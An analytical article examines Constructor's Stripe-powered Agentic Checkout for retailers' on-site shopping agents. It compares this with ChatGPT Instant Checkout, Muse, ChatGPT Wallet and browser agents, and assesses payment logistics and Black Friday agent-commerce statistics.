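Constructor's set-up steps don't match the managed checkout well either. Bacudo doesn't mention uploading a catalogue to Stripe or sending a connection request that an agent's operator must accept. The managed checkout also addresses a problem that a retailer's own agent doesn't have. An outside assistant that collects card details needs a safe way to pass them to the seller, which is why Stripe created the Shared Payment Token. On the retailer's own site, the shopper can give the details directly to the retailer's payment processor.

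Constructor therefore probably uses Stripe's ordinary checkout sessions and embedded payment components, with the retailer's own credentials. These work wherever Stripe accepts sellers, including Australia, and they support Link. This is an inference, and some evidence contradicts it. Stripe's staff said in their talk that US businesses could sign up to put the suite's checkout into their own products, and Stripe's *Embed commerce into your AI interface* describes an "embedded" version for this purpose. Bacudo's two steps could also be a simplified account, and companies use the word "globally" loosely.

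Agentic Checkout is less likely to use payment links, which Stripe suggests to retailers that build their own agents. A payment link normally opens a separate page hosted by Stripe, and Constructor says it has removed that kind of detour.

An outsider may struggle to tell the difference from the form, because Stripe built the suite's checkout from the same components. If an Australian retailer took payments in its agent, that would be strong evidence that the agent doesn't use the managed checkout. A developer guide from Constructor would settle the question.

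The answer matters to retailers because the managed checkout would require them to keep another copy of their prices and stock up to date at Stripe, which recommends refreshing both every 15 minutes. A shoe could then sell out but still be listed as in stock in Constructor's copy, Stripe's copy, or both. With the ordinary components, the retailer's server can send Stripe the current price when the shopper asks to pay.

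### The retailer as seller

In either case, the retailer is almost certainly the merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller and is responsible for tax, refunds and disputed payments. Shoppers return the shoes to the shop, and the shop's name appears on their card statement. Stripe's staff say that sellers keep this role in the managed checkout. Constructor's version uses the retailer's own Stripe credentials, which suggests that the retailer keeps the role there too.

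Constructor could have placed itself between the retailer and the customer's payment. Stripe's *Sell through agents as a SaaS platform* explains how software companies can do this. In one arrangement, the seller pays Stripe's fee and can also pay the software company a fee on each sale. In another, the customer pays through the software company, which pays Stripe's fee and transfers the money to the seller. Even then, a setting can keep the seller as merchant of record.

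If Constructor uses each retailer's own Stripe keys, it never handles the shoppers' money and can't automatically take a share of each order. It would have to add any charge for the feature to the retailer's ordinary bill. This makes it a little less likely that Constructor charges a share of sales, although it could still count the orders and invoice the retailer for its share.

### Running two processors

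A retailer that adds Stripe only for the agent, and keeps a processor such as Adyen for everything else, can try the feature without moving all its payments to Stripe. But the $70.80 from the chat then comes through Stripe, while payment for the same shoes at the ordinary checkout comes through the other processor, and the retailer has to keep track of both.

Each processor pays the retailer on its own schedule, after deducting its own fees, so the finance team has to match two sets of payouts to orders. Refunds also have to go through the processor that took the payment. If a shopper buys shoes in the chat and returns them to a physical store, the store's till may be connected only to the other processor. The staff then need a way to send the refund through Stripe, or they may have to offer store credit instead.

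The retailer also has two sets of fraud rules. If its main processor blocks a delivery address after three orders with stolen cards, Stripe won't automatically block it too, so the thief can still try to order through the chat. Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, draws on transactions from across Stripe, so it can recognise some stolen cards even for a new seller. But it won't have the retailer's own customer history unless the retailer supplies it.

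A card that a regular customer saved at the ordinary checkout is usually stored with the retailer's other payment processor, so Stripe's form can't offer it. The customer then has to use Link or type in the card again.

The extra fees are probably the smallest of these problems. Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment has long been 2.9% plus 30 cents, which comes to $2.35 on the shoe order. If the retailer's main processor charges 2.2% plus 10 cents, or $1.66, Stripe costs about 70 cents more per order, or roughly $350 a month for 500 chat orders. At a profit of $20 a pair, the retailer would need about 18 additional sales a month to cover this. Matching payouts and handling refunds could easily cost more than the fees.

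Many large retailers already use several payment processors, such as one for each region, and have software that combines the records. Adding another is fairly routine for them, but it would be a much bigger change for a mid-sized shop with a single processor.

Stripe's managed checkout may offer a way around the problem. Stripe sends requests, called "hooks", to the seller's server at set points in a purchase, and the seller can use them to take the payment with its own processor. So far, only selected US businesses can use the version that handles every checkout event. Bacudo does not mention such an option for Agentic Checkout.

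### Discounts, points, gift cards and full carts

Many purchases involve discount codes, loyalty points or gift cards. Bacudo's account of the launch doesn't cover these, so retailers will have to ask Constructor about them.

A sale price that everyone gets is already in the catalogue, so it is easier to handle than a discount code. A code for 10% off would reduce the price of the shoes to $54, the tax to $4.32, and the total to $64.32. If the chat can't accept the code, the shopper either pays $6.48 too much or uses the ordinary checkout.

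Stripe can apply discounts, and its managed checkout accepts a file of codes, deals and free delivery offers. But most shops keep their discount rules in their own e-commerce software, which may contain years of special cases, such as "three for the price of two, except on sale items". Copying all the rules into Stripe would be tedious and error-prone. The agent would do better to send the cart to the shop's software and charge the total it returns.

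A shopper can earn or spend loyalty points only if the purchase is connected to their account with the retailer. A shopper who pays through Link without signing in to the shop may use a different email address from the one on their loyalty account, and so earn no points. When a shopper spends points, the retailer's loyalty system has to reduce the total before the payment but deduct the points only if the payment succeeds. Otherwise, a shopper whose card is declined loses the points without getting the order.

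Gift cards pose a similar problem because the retailer or its gift card provider keeps the balance. If a shopper used a $25 gift card on the shoes, the shop would deduct $25 from the card's balance and charge the remaining $45.80 through Stripe. If the bank declined that charge, the shop would have to return the $25 to the card. Retailers' ordinary checkouts already do this, and a new checkout has to connect to the same system or it can't accept gift cards.

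Stripe's software can handle several products in one purchase, since a checkout session holds a list of items, each with its own quantity. Constructor says on its Shopping Agent product page that the agent can build entire carts from a request such as a week of vegetarian dinners, so payment for a full cart would be an obvious feature to add if the October version doesn't already have it.

The shopper may already have a cart on the retailer's site. Someone who added socks yesterday and buys shoes in the chat today would probably expect one parcel and one delivery charge. If the chat has a separate cart, the order won't include the socks, and the shopper may pay another $6 to have them delivered. Alhena's assistant avoids this on some e-commerce platforms by adding products to the shop's own cart. Constructor could do the same, since the product card in its shared components has an add-to-cart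 button, but the button alone doesn't show what happens when the shopper pays in the chat.

Groceries are the hardest case because the final price may not be known until the order is packed. A chicken may weigh more than expected, or the shop may replace an out-of-stock yoghurt with a more expensive brand. Grocers therefore authorise an estimated amount, sometimes with a margin added, and capture the actual amount later. A chat checkout that takes full payment immediately would work for a shoe shop, but a grocer using it would often have to issue small refunds or make extra charges.

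## How this differs from buying through ChatGPT, Muse or a browser agent

Companies and reporters also use "agentic checkout" for arrangements that have little in common with Constructor's. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), for example, used the phrase for OpenAI's plans to sell products inside ChatGPT. The arrangements can differ in whose agent it is, where the purchase happens, who approves the payment, and what credential the seller receives. A credential is whatever lets the seller collect the money, such as a card number or a temporary code that stands in for one.

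Constructor's agent works for the retailer, and the purchase happens on the retailer's site or app. The shopper approves the payment by filling in the form and pressing the button. The retailer then probably receives an ordinary payment through its own Stripe account.

| Route | Whose agent | Where the purchase happens | Who approves the payment | What the seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructor's Agentic Checkout | The retailer's | The retailer's site or app | The shopper, by paying | Probably an ordinary Stripe payment |
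| ChatGPT's Instant Checkout (September 2025 to March 2026) | OpenAI's | ChatGPT | The shopper, by paying | A Shared Payment Token |
| ChatGPT sending shoppers to a shop | OpenAI's | The shop's own checkout | The shopper, by paying | An ordinary payment |
| Muse with Link | Meta's, working for the consumer | The shop's own checkout | The consumer, in the chat with Muse | A Link payment or a single-use virtual card |
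| OpenAI's dots with ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI's, working for the consumer | The shop's own checkout | The consumer, with a fingerprint or similar check | A card network's payment token |
| Other browser agents | Usually the consumer's | The shop's own checkout | Depends on the agent | Whatever the agent enters in the form |

The rows overlap a little because "personal" describes whom an agent works for and "browser" describes how it operates. Muse is both when it fills in a shop's checkout page.

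### Buying inside ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It looked much like Constructor's checkout does now. According to Stripe's description at the launch, a shopper asked for recommendations and chose a product, and the chat then showed a Stripe payment form that accepted Link. But the agent was OpenAI's, and the shops had no control over the rest of the conversation.

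Because the shopper was paying in ChatGPT for shoes in another company's warehouse, OpenAI and the seller needed an agreed way to exchange the order and the money. A retailer selling through its own agent doesn't have this problem. Stripe and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) together to handle the exchange. It is an open standard, so other AI companies and payment processors can use it too.

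Under ACP, the assistant sends the seller's server the product number and the delivery address. The server replies with the price, delivery options, tax and total, which the assistant shows to the shopper. If the shopper picks faster delivery, the assistant requests a new total. Once the shopper pays, the assistant sends the order with a payment credential, and the seller accepts or declines the order. The seller takes the payment, ships the goods and handles returns, as with any other order.

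Instant Checkout's credential was a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe issued after the shopper chose a payment method. The token was valid only for one seller and one cart total, so a thief who intercepted the one for the $70.80 shoe order couldn't have spent it at another shop or charged $500 to it. Stripe's tokens can also expire after a set time, and the seller can track each one until then. ChatGPT never received the card number. The seller could charge the token through Stripe or handle the payment with another provider and still get Stripe's fraud scores.

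This kind of token can't be used to check whether the order is right. If ChatGPT had ordered the royal blue shoes instead of the navy ones, the seller and the total would still have matched.

Stripe estimated that connecting a shop to ACP could take up to six months for each new agent, because the shop had to run a public server for orders and meet each agent's own catalogue requirements. Stripe had a reason to choose a high figure, since it was announcing a product that does this work for the shop. Even so, a retailer with its own agent has only that one agent to connect to its order system.

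Instant Checkout lasted about six months. OpenAI removed it for Shopify merchants and other retailers on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

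The missing features suggest what "flexible" meant. OpenAI had planned to add carts with several items later, TechInformed reports, so the first version was of little use for a week's groceries. Walmart replaced it with an app inside ChatGPT that supports Walmart accounts, loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payments. These are ordinary checkout features that a simple payment form lacks, and Constructor's customers will want them too. Poor sales may have been another reason, since Walmart had reported a much lower conversion rate inside ChatGPT than on its own site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

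The change was particularly sharp for Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of millions of merchants. In September 2025, Shopify had promised sales inside ChatGPT with "no links or redirects", according to Digital Commerce 360. ChatGPT now opens the merchant's own shop in a browser inside the ChatGPT app, and the shopper uses the merchant's checkout.

Sources differ on whether OpenAI ended Instant Checkout entirely. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's documentation still listed it as available to approved partners after the March announcement. By November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described it as discontinued. A few partners may have kept it for a while, but an ordinary retailer couldn't rely on it.

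Retailers still use ACP, but now mostly to send OpenAI their product data and promotions so that ChatGPT can show current prices. Sephora does this and is also a Constructor customer. A retailer can use both channels, so a shopper might find a Sephora lipstick through ChatGPT or through an assistant on Sephora's site. Stripe also uses ACP for a "Buy now" button on Facebook advertisements, where the shopper pays with details saved in Meta's wallet and doesn't need an AI agent to choose the product.

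Shared Payment Tokens have also spread beyond ChatGPT. The instalment company Zip announced in June 2026 that it would support them in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Zip and Stripe Bring Flexible Payment Options to Agentic Transactions* (2026).

### A personal agent with a wallet

A personal AI agent can take over more of the work. Meta's Muse can search many shops for a product, go through checkout and pay without the consumer having to open the shop's site.

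To use it for the running shoes, a consumer in the United States connects a Link account to Muse and describes the pair. Muse finds one, goes to the shop's checkout and reports the total in the chat. Once the consumer approves the total, Muse can pay with a card saved in the Link account if the shop accepts Link. For any other shop, Link issues a temporary virtual card that is valid only for the approved purchase. Stripe says Muse never receives the real card number.

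Muse can buy from so many shops because it pays with a virtual card. A Shared Payment Token works only if the shop's software supports it, but a virtual card works in the card form that nearly every online shop already has. The shop doesn't have to join a programme or know that Muse exists. The order may look like any other card payment to the shop's payment processor.

The card's limit also protects against late changes. Suppose the consumer approves $64.80 for the shoes with tax, and the shop then adds $6 for delivery. A card limited to the approved purchase should fail at $70.80, and Muse would have to ask the consumer again. Stripe doesn't describe this case, so the exact behaviour is a guess.

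Approval in Muse is a weaker check on the purchase than approval in a Constructor chat, because a shopper on a retailer's site can look at the product page and choose the size before paying. A Muse user approves a total and may depend on Muse for everything else, including whether the size 9 in the cart is a US or UK size.

Like Muse, the agents Grok Bot and Instinct have access to Link through arrangements with Stripe, which says Link has more than 300 million users worldwide. OpenAI instead built its own wallet with the card networks. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 to let its personal agents, called dots, make purchases for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

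The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, and OpenAI keeps a record of the approval. American Express, Mastercard or Visa then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token, and neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card (Constantin, 2026).

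OpenAI has greatly changed its approach to purchases in just over a year. Instant Checkout completed the sale in ChatGPT and required the seller's software to support a new protocol. With ChatGPT Wallet, the dot goes to the shop's website with something that works like a card, which businesses can accept with their existing systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). This arrangement is much closer to Muse's than to Constructor's.

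OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product categories or time. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting people to eventually delegate purchases "entirely". For example, a runner could let a dot spend up to $80 on replacement shoes at any time in the spring, and the dot would place the order without anyone looking at it first. In Constructor's version, the shopper always presses the button, and the launch coverage doesn't suggest that Constructor plans to change this.

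### A browser agent on the shop's ordinary pages

Muse and dots have to use web pages that shops designed for people. A browser agent reads a page through its code, a screenshot or both, finds the postcode box, fills it in and looks for the next button. This works on most sites but is slow, and small unexpected details can stop it. A pop-up offering 10% off may cover the button, or a menu may open only when a mouse pointer passes over it. Many shops also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out.

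WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page give the agent a list of functions, such as one for entering a delivery address, along with the information each function needs. The agent calls that function and supplies the address, so it doesn't have to find the boxes on the screen. People visiting the same page see the usual form.

Stripe has added WebMCP to Stripe Checkout, its ready-made payment page. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) presented the work in September. According to Stripe, checkout is 39% faster for agents that use WebMCP, and browser agents can complete it without a CAPTCHA 98% of the time.

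Both figures are ambiguous. If a checkout used to take an agent 100 seconds, "39% faster" could mean that it now takes 61 seconds or, if Stripe is comparing speeds, about 72. Stripe's product page doesn't give the original checkout time. The 98% could be the share of all attempts that succeed without a CAPTCHA, or only the share of successful purchases in which none appeared. In the second case, an agent could fail to complete half its purchases for other reasons without lowering the figure. Neither figure covers the earlier steps on the shop's own pages, where the agent has to find the right shoe and choose the size.

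Shopify made a similar move a week before Constructor's launch. On 28 September 2026, Shopify's Gil Greenberg announced that browser agents could check out on the websites of all eligible Shopify merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). This could affect many shops, since Shopify supplies 118 of the 2,000 largest online retailers in North America, by Digital Commerce 360's count, as well as many small merchants.

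Other companies are blocking or limiting agents. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site almost as soon as Meta launched it, and United Airlines announced in November that it would restrict agents' access, Steele reports. Some banks have blocked agents too. Shops can also block agents by accident, because firewalls and fraud systems often treat automated visitors as attackers. OpenAI has published a guide to help businesses avoid this and is working on the problem with Stripe and other payment and fraud companies, according to Constantin.

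Constructor's agent doesn't face these obstacles, because the shopper is a person using an ordinary browser and the agent is part of the site. For the same reason, Agentic Checkout does little for a retailer that wants to sell to Muse. An outside agent that has already chosen a product has no obvious reason to chat with the shop's assistant, and would probably go straight to the product page and the ordinary checkout.

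### Was Constructor first?

Constructor claims to be the first company with a Stripe-powered checkout in an on-site shopping agent. Without "on-site", the claim would be false, because Instant Checkout put a Stripe payment form into a chat a year earlier. A shopper would have noticed little difference between the two when paying.

Wizard, an independent shopping agent founded by Marc Lore and Melissa Bridgeford, is also similar to Agentic Checkout, but it is a separate service rather than part of a retailer's site. By March 2026 it was advertising everything from search to secure checkout "in a single interface", in a press release that also involved Stripe.

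Anthropic came closer to Constructor's market on 2 September 2026, when it released prebuilt code that retailers can use to make shopping agents with Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026) reports that Anthropic left checkout to the retailers and their partners. A retailer could have used Stripe in such an agent in September, but would have had to add it itself. BigCommerce, which supplies software for online shops, and its partner Firmly brought shopping agents to merchants' own sites in November, according to PYMNTS. Those agents came too late to affect the claim, whatever they can do at checkout.

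Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, added Stripe, PayPal and Amazon Pay to its platform for building agents in November 2026, also after Constructor's launch. In May, AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) had already announced a preview of payments on the platform, built with Stripe and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. That version was for software agents buying web content, data access or other agents' services, rather than for people buying goods such as shoes. For example, a developer might use it to let a research agent pay a few cents for an article.

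The best reason to doubt Constructor's claim is still the remark in Stripe's talk that many AI shopping services were already experimenting with their own checkout. Stripe's staff didn't name the services, but if one was another software company's product for retailers' sites, the claim could be false.

The claim is therefore probably true as worded, and no product named here contradicts it. But it is of little use to a retailer, because companies in this market often claim to be first with a carefully chosen combination of features. AWS called its May preview the first managed payment service designed for autonomous agents, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first to both hide the user's card from the agent and require a security check for every purchase. Muse with Link already hid the card, so OpenAI's claim depends on the security check. A retailer choosing between such products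 would learn more from the list of what each one can't yet do.

### What a retailer keeps and gives up

A retailer with its own agent can learn from what shoppers tell it. If a runner mentions flat feet, a $70 budget and a race in April, the retailer can use these details to recommend shoes now and perhaps socks later. If the runner shops through ChatGPT or Muse instead, OpenAI or Meta has those details, and the retailer may learn only which shoes to send and where. On Stripe's ACP route, the retailer is still the merchant of record, but its relationship with the customer begins with the order.

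Visits from agents could also distort the record of clicks and purchases that Constructor's software uses to rank products. A person may look at eight pairs of shoes before choosing one, whereas Muse may compare products elsewhere, open a single page and buy. If such visits became common, the ranking could start to reflect Muse's behavior as well as people's preferences, unless Constructor's software separated agents' visits from people's.

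A retailer has the most control over presentation on its own site, where it chooses the photographs, the wording and the goal of the ranking. ChatGPT displays products side by side with prices, reviews and features, so a shop that competes on service or atmosphere has little room to show it. The in-app browser gives the merchant back some control because the last steps take place in its own shop. Walmart's app gives the retailer more control, but a small retailer may not have the staff to build one. As a middle option, OpenAI has since November offered eligible US businesses a Business Agent in ChatGPT that answers questions about their goods, according to EconoTimes.

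The retailer's and the shopper's interests differ most on price comparison. If the $60 shoes cost $50 at another shop, the retailer has no reason to have its agent mention it. A quick checkout also leaves the shopper less time to look. An agent that searches many shops can find the cheaper pair, which benefits both the shopper and the cheaper shop. Personal agents may also be biased, for instance if their makers take money from sellers, but they can recommend a competitor.

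OpenAI collected a fee on completed Instant Checkout sales, according to Times of AI. Constantin reports that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now. Constructor's fee, if any, is unknown.

Whether an outside assistant's fee is worth paying depends on whether the customer would have bought from the retailer anyway. Suppose the assistant charged 5% on the $60 shoes, or $3, and the retailer made $20 on each pair before the fee. If the buyer had never heard of the shop, the retailer would earn $17 that it wouldn't otherwise have had. If the buyer was a regular customer who would have come to the site anyway, the retailer would lose $3. With an on-site agent, the retailer pays no commission to an outside assistant, but the agent can sell only to people who have already come to the site.

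Retailers haven't settled on one approach. In March 2026, Gap was moving into checkout inside AI chats, while Shopify was offering its merchants a way to appear in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and keep the checkout on their own sites, according to Axios. Stripe can earn money whichever route shoppers prefer, because it handles payment for Constructor's agent and supplies the tokens for ACP, the wallet for Muse and a checkout page for browser agents.

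### Following sales from outside agents

In November, Constructor introduced Commerce AEO, which tracks shoppers who arrive from outside assistants and lets retailers compare sales by assistant, product and category. It also monitors how often a retailer's products appear in AI-generated answers and which rival brands appear beside them, Bacudo reports.

Retailers seem to need something like this. Constructor cites a study in which 37% of online merchants could identify visits from AI platforms but couldn't tell whether those visits led to sales. It also cites Adobe's finding that visits from AI platforms to US retail sites were 71% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. That is rapid growth, but we can't tell how much of a retailer's business is at stake without knowing what share of all visits comes from AI platforms.

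Constructor illustrates Commerce AEO with a sporting goods retailer whose shoes often appear when people ask an assistant for the best running shoes. They appear less often for "best running shoes for flat feet", a more specific request that could lead to more purchases. Commerce AEO could find that the product data lacks details about arch support and suggest adding them. It can also write product descriptions, FAQs and buying guides.

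This advice is sensible if the shoes support the arch. People who ask such a specific question are probably closer to buying, and adding the missing detail would also help the retailer's own agent. But a retailer that added "arch support" to every shoe's description would attract the wrong customers and have many of the shoes returned.

This tracking works best when a shopper follows a link from the assistant to the shop, which is how ChatGPT has mostly worked since March. It is harder when someone reads about the shoes in ChatGPT on a phone and later types the shop's address into a laptop, because the visit will normally look unrelated to the chat. It is also harder when a purchase is completed inside a chat, because the shopper may never visit the shop's site and the retailer would have to identify the purchase from the order. Constructor says Commerce AEO also covers Muse and Instinct,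 but Bacudo doesn't explain how it recognises them or whether it distinguishes an agent that buys from a person the agent has sent.

A retailer that uses both Constructor products will also have to decide which one to credit for a sale. A runner could find the shop through ChatGPT, ask the on-site agent about sizes and pay in that agent's chat. Commerce AEO could attribute that sale to ChatGPT, and a report on Agentic Checkout could include it too, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

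## Whether shoppers use it and whether it raises sales

When Constructor launched Agentic Checkout, it cited figures on the growth of AI shopping in general. None of them measures how many people have paid inside a retailer's own agent.

According to Bacudo, Constructor cited research in which four in ten shoppers had used agentic shopping tools. Bacudo doesn't name the study or give its country, sample size or definition of an agentic shopping tool. The definition matters because far more people have probably asked ChatGPT for a gift idea than have let Muse buy a gift.

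Constructor also cited Stripe data in which 80% of Link customers had used a chat-based agent in the past month, and half used AI for shopping research at least monthly. These numbers probably come from a survey, since Stripe's payment records wouldn't show whether someone had chatted with an AI. Bacudo's account doesn't include the sample size or the questions. Many of the 80% probably used agents only for things other than shopping, such as homework or emails. Link customers have also chosen to store their card details with Stripe, so they may be more comfortable with new ways to pay than most shoppers.

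Constructor reports that the number of companies deploying its agents rose by 900%, or tenfold, in a year. Without the starting number, this could mean a rise from 3 companies to 30 or from 30 to 300. The agents couldn't take payments during that year, so the growth means that more shops could now add the checkout, but it doesn't measure how many have.

### What AI agents bought over Black Friday

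The weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026, was the first big shopping season for personal agents such as Muse. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents that weekend, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the New York Times. Over the same weekend in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Agents therefore accounted for about 0.05% of Stripe's payments, or less if its total grew in 2026.

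Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the newspaper that the technology was three months old and that people who used it seemed to be coming back. He is right about the age, since Meta introduced Muse in September, but Stripe profits when users return.

Tedeschi also published daily figures, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*. From the previous Friday to Black Friday, spending through agents rose 95%, purchases rose 71% and the number of shoppers using agents rose 49%. These figures imply that the average shopper made about 15% more purchases and that the average purchase was about 14% larger. One in three of the Black Friday shoppers using agents had never bought through one before. People buy more on Black Friday than on an ordinary Friday anyway, so the comparison mixes the growth of agents with the effect of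 the sales.

Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports much larger growth. According to its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), agents placed 197 times as many orders from 26 to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. The 2025 base was small. Muse, which placed 53% of the agent orders Forter saw in the week before Cyber Monday, didn't exist then. If agents had placed 10 orders in the 2025 season, for example, 197 times as many would be 1,970, which is still few for a network that approved $9.9 billion of purchases over the same days.

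In Forter's data, orders placed through agents averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Part of this gap could come from what people ask agents to buy, rather than from agents persuading them to spend more. Over the 90 days to 29 November, travel orders through agents averaged $509 and food deliveries $119.

Shopify reported that agents sold 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, points out that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. Shopify's 3.3 is hard to compare with Forter's 197 because the companies may count different things and started from different bases. Both figures could be right even if agents have a very small share of the market. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts autonomous agents at under 1% of transactions over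 the Black Friday weekend.

### Why these totals miss Constructor's checkout

Forter counts an "agentic order" only when the agent completes the purchase on the shopper's behalf. In Constructor's checkout, the shopper presses the button, so those purchases wouldn't count. Stripe's $20 million probably excludes them too, since Landymore describes that figure as orders placed by agents.

The low totals are therefore not evidence that shoppers dislike Agentic Checkout, and the fast growth is not evidence that they like it.

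Forter also distinguishes agentic orders from two broader measures that appear in many holiday reports. AI-referred traffic is visits from people who follow a link from an assistant to a shop. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part, such as suggesting a brand. Both measures give much larger numbers than agentic orders. One in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). That figure could include someone who asked ChatGPT for toy ideas and then drove to a toy shop.

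Visits to retail sites from AI assistants are growing quickly but remain rare. Emarketer found that such visits to US retail sites rose 393% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while Bain's analysis of Similarweb data put them at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Both figures appear in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

The best sign that people will use a shop's own agent comes from Amazon. Wahba cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney in which Amazon's AI shopping assistant supported $12 billion in incremental sales in a year, or 2% of Amazon's business. "Incremental" should mean sales that Amazon wouldn't otherwise have made, which are hard to estimate, so the $12 billion is uncertain. A typical Amazon shopper also already has an address and a card on file, an advantage that most of Constructor's customers lack. The figure is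 evidence that an on-site assistant can reach a lot of people, but not that a new way to pay would help.

Forter's data shows that 85% of agent orders went through commerce protocols such as ACP in the week of 7 September. By the week of 23 November, only 20% did, and agents completed the rest on shops' ordinary pages. ChatGPT still placed some orders through ACP, so at least a few sellers kept that route after OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout in March. A retailer that adds payment to its chat therefore still needs an ordinary checkout that works well, both for most of its human customers and for agents like Muse.

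### Would shoppers trust a payment form in a chat?

People are much more willing to ask AI about products than to let it pay. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

Other surveys mostly measure trust in AI recommendations, which is easier to give than trust in AI to handle payments. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78% trusted the recommendations they got from AI and 37% had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping.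 Shoppers risk nothing by trusting a recommendation until they act on it, so neither survey is a good guide to whether they would trust AI with payments.

The caution about payments is reasonable. In a test that Wahba describes, Visa had 22 personal AI agents each make 15 shopping trips for a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work well for games.

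The research firm Forrester predicts that most people will still be casual users of conversational AI in 2027, while a small group, mostly Gen Z, moves towards shopping through agents. That group made up 5% of the participants in Forrester's study, according to *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026).

Agentic Checkout requires less trust than any of this, because the AI has no authority to spend money. More than 23% of people would probably be willing to use it if they understood how it works.

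Many shoppers won't understand that their card number goes directly to Stripe, because it may look as if they're typing it into a chatbot. A familiar button, such as Link or Apple Pay, could help, as could a note that the assistant doesn't have access to the card number.

Some older evidence suggests that people buy less when they know they are dealing with a machine. A 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Tannenbaum (2026) describes in *Selling in the Wild*, tested chatbots that offered loan renewals. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers. Telling customers at the start of the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. I don't expect anything like that drop today, because people have since become used to chatbots and a pair of shoes is a smaller commitment than a loan.

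To learn how shoppers behave with a real payment form, which surveys can't establish, a retailer using Agentic Checkout could count how many open the form, how many complete the payment, and how many leave the form but buy through the ordinary checkout within a day. If the last group is large, that would suggest shoppers want the products but don't want to pay in the chat.

### Three times as likely to buy

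After the holiday weekend, Constructor reported that shoppers who used retailers' AI shopping agents were three times as likely to buy, with a 13% higher average order value (The Agile Brand Guide, *From Finding Deals to Filling Carts*, 2026). These figures are for the agents in general, not for payments in the chat.

Shoppers who choose to use an agent may already have been more interested in buying, so the agent itself may not have tripled their chance of buying. For example, someone who needs running shoes by Saturday has more reason to ask about sizes than someone browsing to pass the time on a train.

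Suppose that 12% of a shop's keen shoppers buy, compared with 1.5% of its casual shoppers, and that the agent has no effect on anybody. Keen shoppers make up 60% of the people who use the agent but only 10% of those who don't.

In a hypothetical example, 12% of keen shoppers and 1.5% of casual shoppers place an order, whether or not they use the agent. If 600 of 1,000 agent users are keen, they place 72 orders and the 400 casual users place 6, for a conversion rate of 7.8%. If only 100 of 1,000 other shoppers are keen, they place 12 orders and the 900 casual shoppers place 13.5 on average, for a rate of 2.55%. Agent users are just over three times as likely to buy because more of them are keen, even though the agent has no effect on sales.

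Agent users in the same shop can also have the higher order value. If keen shoppers spend $80 per order and casual ones $60, agent users average $78.46 and the others $69.41, a difference of 13%.

I chose these numbers to match Constructor's result. They show that the result would look the same whether the agents had a large effect, a small one or none, so they aren't evidence that the agents are useless. Comparing agent users with other shoppers who viewed as many pages or bought as often in the past would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a shop's data can't fully capture how much someone wants the shoes.

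Some evidence suggests that keen shoppers do choose AI. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases had bigger budgets and expected to spend 46% more than average. If they had those budgets before they used AI, then AI doesn't explain the higher expected spending.

Several other figures have the same weakness. Walmart reported that users of Sparky, its shopping assistant, spent 35% more per order than the average customer, according to Wahba. Someone planning a week's meals has more reason to use Sparky than someone buying a lightbulb, and also spends more.

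Comparisons between companies can have the same problem. According to the Agile Brand Guide's report on Cyber Week, sales grew 69% faster at brands with AI shopper agents than at traditional retailers. If sales at traditional retailers grew by 5%, for example, sales at the brands with agents would have grown by about 8.5%. But a company that can afford a shopping agent may also have a better site, a larger advertising budget or more fashionable products, and any of these could explain the extra growth.

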